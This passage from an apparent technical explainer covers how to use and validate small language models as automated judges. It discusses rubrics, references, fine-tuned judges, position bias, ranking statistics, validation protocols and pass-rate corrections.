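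The 0.6B model got worse with the rubric, falling from 47.8% to 44.0%, but seven worked examples raised it to 58.0%. Worked examples take a lot of compute, though, because the judge has to reread all of them for each new pair. For the 4B model, seven examples raised average accuracy by 4.5 points with about eight times the compute of the plain prompt, while a rubric raised it by 4.9 points with about 1.3 times the compute.

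A checklist breaks the judgment into smaller questions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, each judge answered six general yes/no questions about a response, plus three to six that another model had written for that request. Kev-4B's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.1% on LLMBar and from 57.3% to 71.0% on RewardBench 2. Since the judge saw only one response at a time, the order of the responses couldn't affect its answers. The strongest decision models gained almost nothing from it, which suggests that the checklist mainly helps judges that are bad at comparing two long texts.

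### References from a stronger model

A small judge is often good at matching an answer to a reference, as the maths results showed, but someone has to supply the reference. Jayarao and colleagues got theirs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. In the Reasoning category, these references raised accuracy by 8.6 points for both the 1.7B and the 4B judge, but the 0.6B judge did slightly worse with them.

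*To Jev or Not to Jev* made the matching more explicit. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each request, and the judge had to say whether a response's final answer agreed with it. Kev-4B's score rose from 66.6% to 88.0% on JudgeBench, usually the hardest test for small judges. The 14 decision models ranged from 66.6% to 84.6% without references, but with them eleven scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, so the choice of judge mattered much less once a stronger model had solved the problem.

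Giving the judge a reference answer fails when there is no single correct answer. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as a word limit, Kev-4B picked the best of four responses 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Random guessing gives 25%. Two responses can both reach the reference's conclusion while only one follows the instructions.

References save little money when each one serves a single comparison. For 1,000 JudgeBench pairs, Kev-4B with references cost $4.47, nearly all of it for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 with reasoning could judge the same pairs for $6.76 and was more accurate.

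The saving is much larger when many answers share a reference. Given 16 answers to each maths, science or knowledge question, Kev-4B picked a correct one 65% of the time with a checklist and 87% with a reference. GPT-5.6 with reasoning picked a correct one 91% of the time, at about 17 times the cost. Using a shared reference suits jobs such as training another model, where the judge grades many attempts at the same problem.

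### Training a small model to judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes three common ways to train a judge. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model writes judgments, and the small model learns to reproduce those with the correct verdict. In preference optimisation, the small model learns from a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own judgments and receives a reward when the verdict is correct.

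The Kev models show what more general training can do. Kev-4B is the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, further trained to make decisions. The training used classification data, policy rules and consumer complaints, but no human preferences between answers. The table compares pairwise or best-of-four choices, averaged over both orders.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 25% |
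| Kev-0.8B | 54.0% | 48.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base version | 60.9% | 49.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, chat version without thinking | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| Kev-9B | 69.1% | 74.7% | 58.0% |

Kev-4B is far better than its base version on LLMBar, but the chat version is a fairer comparison because the base version had no instruction tuning. Kev-4B is not reliably better than the chat version on JudgeBench or LLMBar, and it is 15 points worse on RewardBench 2.

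The training reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 20 points to 6, but it barely changed position bias. When the order of the answers was swapped, the base version reversed 40.0% of its JudgeBench verdicts and the trained version, Kev-4B, reversed 38.6%.

Training a model for evaluation doesn't guarantee a good judge either. Wang and colleagues tested Prometheus-2-7B, a 2024 model built for grading, in 12 combinations of format, explanation and scoring method. On RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, it never scored above 54.4%. Format made a large difference on MT-Bench, where the model agreed with unanimous human voters on 81.6% of pairs when it scored each answer separately, but on only 33.4% when it had to choose directly without explaining. A model used in a format that suits it can therefore judge better than a specialised model used in the wrong format.

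Narrower training has produced much larger gains. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on six yes/no criteria, including whether a reply contains a hallucination and whether an agent has given a tool the right parameters. They trained a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each criterion. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

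| Judge | Average over six criteria |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.5% |
| Trained only to choose between two responses | 75.9% |
| Trained on single labelled responses | 87.9% |
| Trained on both | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained for the task | 78.6% |

A larger model made the pairs by rewriting each labelled response so that it should get the opposite label. A second model checked each pair in both orders. The two responses were meant to differ only in the feature that decides the label, so that the judge could learn to look for it. But training on pairs alone hardly helped with single responses, which suggests that what a judge learns in one format may not carry over to another.

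This doesn't make Qwen3-8B a better judge than Gemini in general. The adapter learned how each dataset's creators applied the criterion from their labels, while Gemini had to infer it without them. The test responses also came from the same datasets as the training responses. The adapter scored 99.6% on hallucinations, and some of that may come from patterns in the dataset that wouldn't appear in other text.

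Other training results point the same way, with a similar caution about the labels:

- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen3-8B judge agreed with a "gold-standard" judge on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The labels came from that other judge, so the small model may also have learned its mistakes.
- *FairJudge* (2026) trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On PandaLM's human labels they agreed with people substantially more often than general-purpose models of similar size. Larger trained judges weren't consistently better than smaller ones.
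- *MENLO* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to rate replies in 47 languages and put every pair into the training data in both orders to reduce position bias.

Training is probably the most promising remedy for someone with a few thousand labelled examples of one well-defined task. If there are no labels but the task has checkable answers, a reference is the better choice. With neither labels nor checkable answers, the main options are reasoning and a written rubric, though a model as small as Qwen3-0.6B may still perform near chance with both.

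## Can a judge that nearly guesses on single answers still rank systems?

Even a judge with 55% accuracy can find the better of two chatbots, given enough comparisons, as long as its errors hurt both chatbots equally. Its individual verdicts are still often wrong, which matters when grading a single answer, such as a student's essay.

### How random errors shrink a difference

Suppose systems X and Y answer the same requests. Let *w* be X's true win rate, the share of requests on which X's answer is better. The judge picks the better answer with probability *a*, whichever system wrote it. It names X if X's answer is better and the judge is right, or if Y's answer is better and the judge is wrong. X's observed win rate is therefore

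$$aw + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Subtracting one half and rearranging gives

$$\text{observed rate} - 0.5 = (2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

The errors shrink X's lead by the factor 2*a* − 1, but X stays ahead as long as *a* is above 0.5. The smaller the lead, the more comparisons it takes to distinguish it from luck. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the lead), the number is about

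$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(2a-1)^2\,(w-0.5)^2}$$

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the power, and 0.25 is the variance of one verdict when the two outcomes are about equally likely. The table uses a true win rate of 60%.

| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 196 |
| 85% | 57% | 400 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,225 |
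| 55% | 51% | 19,600 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

*Our Own Jev* measured 176 milliseconds per comparison for its 4B judge, so 19,600 comparisons would take just under an hour. Finding 19,600 different requests and having both systems answer them is harder. Judging the same 196 pairs a hundred times can't replace this, because a judge repeats many of its mistakes and the 196 requests may happen to suit one system.

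The formula also explains why the result of a comparison can hold even when some verdicts change. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety tests, win rates stayed within one point between runs, even for the judges that changed some of their votes.

### Errors that favor one system

All of this assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever system is better. If it isn't, let *a*<sub>X</sub> be its accuracy when X's answer is better and *a*<sub>Y</sub> its accuracy when Y's is. The observed win rate becomes

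$$a_X w + (1-a_Y)(1-w)$$

Suppose X writes longer answers than Y and the judge is biased toward length, so the judge is right 80% of the time when X is better but 60% of the time when Y is. If X's true win rate is 45%, the judge will pick X in 58% of comparisons. This judge is right on 69% of comparisons, far more than the 55% judge in the table, but it ranks the wrong system first, and more comparisons would only make that result look more certain.

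Large judges can have this problem too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) checked GPT-5.2's verdicts against human preferences in a comparison involving Qwen3-235B. It estimated that the verdicts matched 64% of the time when people preferred one side and 50% of the time when they preferred the other. If these estimates are right, the first side's observed win rate is 50% plus 0.14 times its true win rate, so it comes out ahead even if people almost never prefer it.

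With enough human labels, you can estimate both accuracies and solve the formula for *w*. But solving it means dividing by *a*<sub>X</sub> + *a*<sub>Y</sub> − 1, which is 0.14 here, so the sampling error is multiplied by about seven. The same paper found that this correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, and that other methods that combine the verdicts with human labels did better.

Without labels, the bias may not be detectable from verdicts alone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had judges compare 30 factual answers, some with elaborate phrases that added no content. Five answers were entirely correct. When the answers were ranked by wins, Llama-3.1-8B's top five included only half of the entirely correct ones, and more comparisons didn't help. Adjusting for elaboration raised the share to 82%.

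The adjustment worked because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality. Otherwise, a judge's verdicts could favor elaborate answers either because the judge is biased or because those answers are better, and the verdicts would look the same. When the researchers made a similar adjustment for length on SummEval, where longer summaries tended to be better, the results got worse. Showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content does isolate the bias, as with padded answers.

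### Bad scores, good rankings

Judges that grade one answer at a time can also rank systems well even when they score them inaccurately. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues showed this in *Judging the Judges* (2024), which shares its main title with a 2026 study of length bias. Their judges marked nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with reference answers in the prompt. The table compares some of these judges with human graders. Scott's pi measures agreement corrected for chance, much like kappa.

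| Judge | Scott's pi | Rank correlation | Score for Llama-2-7B chat | Score for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | – | – | 56% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.98 | 54.5% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 57% | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 69% | 96.3% |
| Program that searches for the reference | 0.64 | 0.99 | 39% | 70% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.26 | 0.71 | 58.5% | 80.5% |

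Mistral-7B overrated every system by 5 to 18 points but ranked them as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. If a judge is equally lenient toward every system, the gaps between systems' scores are multiplied by Youden's J (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge), but the ranking stays the same. Mistral-7B's J is 0.70 by the paper's estimates, so the true gap of 35.5 points between the two systems in the table should shrink to about 25, close to the 27-point gap in Mistral-7B's scores.

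Gemma-2B, the judge closest to guessing, overrated all four base models (models without instruction tuning) by 7.5 to 17 points and underrated four of the five chat models. As a result, it ranked GPT-4 Turbo fourth, although human graders put that model first by a wide margin.

This was an easy test of ranking because the systems' true scores ranged from 56% to 91.5% and the judges had reference answers. Mistral-7B was far from guessing.

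The argument about order also depends on having only two labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) explain formally why judges are better suited to ranking with two-level scores than with more levels. A judge might score true 1s and 3s correctly but give true 2s an average of 1.2. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 would then average 1.2, while a system with 55% 1s and 45% 3s would get its true average of 1.9. The judge would rank the worse system first even though it treats both systems alike.

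### Why errors on distant pairs cost more

The shrinkage formula gives the judge the same accuracy on every pair, but real judges usually do better when the difference in quality is large. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking, allows for this. It gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

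The stronger item wins 55% of the time when the gap in strength is 0.2, and 98% of the time when the gap is 4. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed verdicts under the model) by exactly the gap, so a reversal changes it 20 times as much for the second pair as for the first.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use this to argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, while reversals on distant pairs do a lot. The log-likelihood alone doesn't prove this, because when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks items by their total wins, and a reversed verdict moves one win from one item to the other however far apart they are.

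When the judge confuses an item with its neighbors in the ranking, the item loses some wins to those just below it and gains some from those just above, so its total hardly changes. Errors on distant pairs don't cancel this way, because the best items have only worse items far from them and can only lose wins, while the worst items can only gain them.

Brocai and Becker checked the argument with simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated human on 60% of pairs. Judges whose errors fell more on distant pairs produced worse rankings. They then tested six real judges on two sets of 200 texts, showing each pair in both orders. The table shows the results for CLEAR, a set of school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding.

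| Judge | Verdicts kept after swap | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |

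Gemma-3-4B reversed its preference on 78% of the pairs, so its single verdicts can't have been more than 61% accurate. Even so, its ranking was about as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. When Gemma-3-4B reversed itself, it almost always chose whichever text was shown first. It seems to have a strong bias toward the first position that only a large difference in quality can overcome. If so, the reversed pairs act as ties, and the remaining 22% contain enough information for a rough ranking.

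Across both sets of texts, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated with ranking quality at 0.90. The correlations for consistency on all pairs (0.56) and on the closest pairs (0.25) were not statistically significant.

These 12 data points from six judges are too few to show that overall consistency is useless, and a correlation of 0.56 could well be real. Both sets contain educational texts (the second is student essays), and answers from competing chatbots may be much closer to one another in quality. The four open judges also used greedy decoding, so their results can't show how much harm a new seed would do.

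### Small judges ranking chatbots

The results for chatbots are less encouraging. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 judges' rankings of 18 systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. The judges made pairwise comparisons on two sets of requests, Arena-Hard and the more general AlpacaEval.

| Judge | Rank correlation, Arena-Hard | Rank correlation, AlpacaEval |
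|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Random errors probably don't explain the low correlations. Comparing every pair of 18 systems on Arena-Hard's 500 requests, in both orders, takes 153,000 verdicts. With that many, even a judge that was right 55% of the time should produce a good ranking if its errors were unrelated to the systems. The weakest judges' verdicts must have either favored certain systems or had almost no relation to quality.

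In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found that judges that agree weakly with human votes on single comparisons can rank systems well or badly. Five commercial judges of unpublished size reassessed 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 with the human votes, but its ranking put only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and got 15 pairs wrong. The kappas are low partly because each label is one person's vote, and partly because the judges could declare ties while the sample contained no human ties.

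People clearly preferred one system in 23 of the pairs that Han and Kim tested. Luna found a statistically significant winner in 14 of these, and 7 of those winners were wrong. Random errors would produce a significant result in the wrong direction less than 2.5% of the time, which averages to fewer than one of the 23 pairs. Luna also scored Anthropic's systems about 24 points higher than the voters did. It ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed to its poor results.

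Haiku needed 25 comparisons to match the human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight of them. A judge can disagree with many individual voters and still be a less noisy guide to what voters prefer on average.

If you have several judges, you can give the less informative ones less weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gap between two systems' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula by a sensitivity for each judge. A sensitivity near zero means the judge's verdicts are almost random with respect to the shared ranking. In one panel, Qwen2.5-7B had a sensitivity of 1.42, while a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had 0.05. On Chatbot Arena data, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. But the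 method estimates sensitivity without human labels, so a bias that most of the judges share can be mistaken for good judgment.

### When the close cases are the ones that matter

Leaderboards and safety decisions often depend on close comparisons, which hardly affect a rank correlation. A developer usually wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's, and already knows that both are better than a model from 2023. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied systems to a test can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

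*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested older automatic metrics for summaries. On the pairs of systems closest in score, the most popular metric agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, if at all.

Gao and colleagues found a similar drop with language-model judges. When they kept only systems within about 40 rating points of each other on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o's rank agreement with people on AlpacaEval fell by 25 points. They had already excluded pairs that couldn't be separated using the human votes. A 40-point rating gap means a win rate of about 56%. A perfect judge needs about 600 comparisons to detect that gap, according to the shrinkage formula, and a judge with 55% accuracy needs about 60,000.

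Judges whose rankings correlate highly can still disagree about which of two models is better. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, two judges agreed on 93% of pass/fail verdicts, and their rankings of seven models had a correlation of 0.964. With seven models and no ties, that means the rankings differed only in the order of one pair of neighboring models. This matters little for a survey of the field, but a lot to someone choosing between those two models.

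Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and leaderboards compare similar systems, but expect the largest gains for now to come from fixing errors on distant pairs. That is reasonable advice for improving a judge, but it doesn't make an existing judge's verdict on two close systems more reliable.

Rare violations make small differences even harder to detect. Suppose one model breaks a safety rule in 1% of its replies and another in 2%. With a perfect judge, you need about 2,300 replies from each model to detect the difference. With a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, you need about 12,800. With one that catches 60% and wrongly flags 40%, you need more than 900,000, even if its error rates are the same for both models. Averaging over many replies also can't help when the decision is whether to block one particular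 reply.

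## How can you test a small model before using it as a grader?

The first step is to write down how accurate the judge has to be for the decision its verdicts will inform. A useful reference point is how often two people agree with each other. Few researchers check their judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* cites an analysis of text generation papers in which fewer than 8% of those that used a judge compared it with human judgment.

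### Collect labelled items from the real task

It helps to settle the prompt and the software before testing, because results for one set-up may not hold for another. In the same study, longer prompts rarely changed accuracy, but they lowered the share of errors that were wrong passes by 28.9 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent fifty items at a time and hid the temperature setting. The model's coherence scores matched on a rerun only 68% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the researchers called the model directly.

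The next step is to draw a random sample of the items the judge will see and have at least two people label each one without seeing the judge's verdict. The test set also needs additional close cases, marked as extras, because easy items can't separate a good judge from a mediocre one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared GPT-6 with Jev, a far cheaper decision model. Both scored above 99% on the 3,286 items that 13 other judges all got right. On items that three to five of those judges got wrong, Jev scored 13 points lower than GPT-6.

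Disagreement between the human labellers should determine which items are close. Judges shouldn't set the labels or the difficulty. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* used the majority verdict of its own 60 judge set-ups as the label whenever at least 90% of them agreed. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so every set-up automatically scored 100% on those items.

Human labels contain mistakes too. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a researcher who couldn't see the labels or the verdicts re-examined 26 answers from HaluEval, a test of factual errors, that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged. The evidence contradicted or failed to support the label in 24 of them. Re-examining only a judge's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it, so it's best to re-examine some items where the judge agreed with the label as well.

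### Score some programs that read nothing

Before running the judge, you can work out the score you would get by always picking the first answer, always saying "correct", always picking the longer answer, or always giving the most common grade. The judge has to beat the best of these scores, which may be well above 50%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark because the better answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. In the rebuilt version, always answering "A" scores exactly 50% on both pairwise tasks, and picking the longer text scores 48% on one and 51% on the other. On the coherence task, giving every summary a 4 is right 34.8% of the time. The best of 25 judges scored 45.2%, which is 10.4 points above that baseline but 25.2 points above the 20% expected from random grades.

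### Make the runs

You can test a small model by having it judge every pair in both orders. In each order, it runs with five seeds at the temperature you plan to use, then once with greedy decoding. Comparing seeds measures sampling noise, comparing orders measures the effect of position, and the greedy runs show whether you need sampling. Response caching should be off, or the software may return a stored verdict instead of running the judge again. For 300 pairs, this comes to 3,600 judgments, or about eleven minutes at the speed reported earlier for a 4B judge.

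It helps to count refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong verdicts. On Bellibatlu and colleagues' relevance task, which uses medical passages, one Claude Sonnet model refused 25% of the requests and gave unreadable replies to another 22%. Most of the other judges refused none. You can report accuracy with these failures counted as errors, which measures the grader as you would deploy it, and also without them, which shows whether a better parser or prompt might make it usable.

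The results should include accuracy with an interval, kappa, run-to-run disagreement and the swap flip rate, all split into clear and close cases.

### How many items are enough?

On 200 independent judgments with two equally likely answers, a guesser will score between 43% and 57% in about 95 of 100 tests. A judge that scores 56% on such a test may therefore be guessing. If its true accuracy is *a*, the number of judgments you need for an 80% chance of telling it apart from a coin is about

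$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(a-0.5)^2}$$

| True accuracy | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 65% | 87 |
| 70% | 49 |

These numbers apply to each group you want to draw a conclusion about. If only 80 of your 784 items are close cases, you won't learn much about whether the judge is guessing on them.

Running more seeds doesn't replace testing more items. Suppose a judge always picks the answer with more commas, and this happens to be right on 112 of 200 pairs, or 56%. Running each pair with ten seeds gives 2,000 verdicts, still 56% correct, but they are the same 200 choices repeated ten times. Mistakenly counting them as 2,000 independent judgments would make 56% look like very strong evidence of skill, because random guessing on that many would usually score between 48% and 52%.

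With *n* items, *k* runs per item and a correlation ρ between two runs' correctness on the same item, the number of independent judgments is effectively

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, about what the small Qwen3 judges showed on LLMBar, the 2,000 verdicts are worth 209.

A bootstrap handles this without a formula. You draw items at random from the test set, putting each one back, and keep all the runs for each item together. You repeat this 2,000 times, calculate the accuracy each time, and take the range of the middle 95% of results. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate their intervals this way. They note that their 250 relevance items come from only 50 topics, so even the items aren't fully independent. Drawing whole topics is safer in that case.

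### A judge that passes until you swap the answers

Suppose a company wants a small model to choose which of two draft replies to send each customer. Three people label 300 pairs, and the company decides in advance that the model must be right at least 75% of the time. The file lists the new system's draft first, and the labellers prefer that draft in 225 pairs.

With the drafts in file order and greedy decoding, the judge picks the better draft in 233 pairs, or 77.7%, which meets the requirement. But always picking the first draft would score 75%, and the judge's kappa is only 0.32. When the company swaps the drafts, the judge is right on only 157 pairs. The table combines the two orders and counts a pair as close if the labellers split two to one.

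| | Clear pairs (180) | Close pairs (120) | All pairs (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| Wrong in both orders | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Preference reversed | 78 | 82 | 160 |
| Swap flip rate | 43% | 68% | 53% |
| Accuracy over both orders | 74% | 51% | 65% |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 70–79% | 46–56% | 62–68% |

In 156 of the 160 reversed pairs, the judge picked whichever draft came first. At the company's working temperature, two runs in the same order disagree on only 5% of pairs, so sampling noise can't explain the reversals and voting over more seeds won't help. The judge's accuracy is clearly below 75%, and it does no better than chance on close pairs, so the company shouldn't let it choose the replies.

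The judge might still work as a first filter. The company could accept a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders, and send the other 53% of pairs to a person. In the test, the judge was right on 115 of the 140 pairs where its verdicts agreed, or 82%, with an interval of roughly 75% to 88%. But the company thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it has to check the rule on new pairs. Consistency also doesn't help much on close pairs, where only 20 of the 38 consistent verdicts were right.

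### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Norman and colleagues propose a shorter procedure with five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report how far the first slot's share of verdicts is from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 with caching off.
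4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This would catch the company's judge, which has a position bias of 0.25, and is a large improvement on reporting raw agreement alone. But it doesn't test different seeds, because all the runs are at temperature 0. The protocol also sets no minimum number of items and no passing score for kappa, and its only baseline is kappa's correction for chance.

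The swap flip rate is also a safer measure than position bias, because opposite leanings can cancel out in a position bias score. Public benchmarks are useful for choosing which judges to try, but judges' rankings change so much from one benchmark to another that the final test should use your own task.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Sometimes you only need a total, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. If you know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, you can correct its total even though the individual verdicts stay wrong. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The correction, which comes from medical testing, is

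$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 60% of answers, the implied true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

The denominator is Youden's J, so the closer the judge is to guessing, the more the formula magnifies small errors. Qwen3-0.6B had a J of only 0.054 when it marked maths answers without a reference, so a one-point change in its observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by almost 19 points. When J is exactly zero, the judge passes the same share of answers however many are correct, so no formula can recover the true rate.

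Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, they calculate that about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. But their example uses an observed pass rate of 30%, which corresponds to a true rate of zero, so the interval can't extend below zero. If the judge passes 50% of answers, their formula gives a margin of about 11 points on each side with 200 labels. Narrowing the whole interval to 10 points takes around 900 labels.

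With that many labels, you may not need the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the correction with averaging the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can be more precise than the average, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. This threshold is higher when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval. Few small judges working without a reference answer are likely to meet it.

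Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently by combining them with the verdicts:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human pass rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all items} - \text{judge's rate on labelled items})$$

The human pass rate comes from the labelled items, and λ controls how much weight the judge's verdicts get. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that in a version called PPI++, λ shrinks towards zero as the judge approaches chance. The estimate then relies on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) used simulations to compare ways of testing whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low. Methods like PPI++ usually did better than a test based on the judge's estimated error rates. That test beat using human labels alone only when the judge was good.

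Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled items have a different true pass rate from the items you want to measure. Their correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Either calculation should use only the random sample, without the close cases you added on purpose, because those cases would change the pass rate and probably the judge's error rates too.

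A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems under test. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
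| Correction, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and correcting with separate rates made it useless. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with an interval for the difference in J, and making weaker claims when these figures are poor.

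### When one verdict decides one case

If the judge will block a reply or fail a student, it is safer to use the lower ends of the intervals for sensitivity and specificity, and to check both measures on close cases.

When violations are rare, most of the replies a judge flags can be harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flagged reply, but not if the system blocks replies automatically. The test set also needs enough violations, because a judge that catches all 20 in a test could still plausibly miss one in six in use.

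### When the verdicts train another model

A grader can be less accurate when its verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from many verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training improves the model when J is above zero, has no systematic effect at zero, and makes the model worse below zero. According to this theory, noise in the verdicts only slows learning as long as J stays above zero. The paper tests this prediction on Python programming tasks.

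That would make even a 55% judge useful, but the theory assumes errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random flips from the much more harmful wrong labels that follow the trained model's own mistakes. A judge that accepts a convincing type of wrong answer rewards the model for producing more of it. An average can hide this problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training with overly lenient software tests looked harmless overall, but nearly half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks.

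So the interval for J should be clearly above zero on the model's own answers, both overall and for each type of task. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring J at the start and end of training, because the answers change as the model learns. It also recommends reporting the share of invalid replies.

If the verdicts will rank systems instead, measure J separately for each system, and don't trust a close ranking if the values differ.

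### When uncertain cases go to a stronger judge

A small judge can decide the easy cases and pass the others to a larger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) developed a version of this with a statistical guarantee on how often the accepted verdicts agree with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) aimed for 85% agreement, and Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B decided most of its Chatbot Arena comparisons without the strongest judge.

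The hard part is choosing how confident the small judge must be. *JEV-as-a-Judge* does this with about 100 labelled items from the user's own task. For each possible threshold, an item scores −1 if the combined system is wrong where the stronger judge alone is right, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

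where *d̄* is the average score, *s* is its standard deviation across items, and *n* is the number of items. This means that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within two points. In simulations, choosing by the average alone lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, while this rule did so about 5% of the time.

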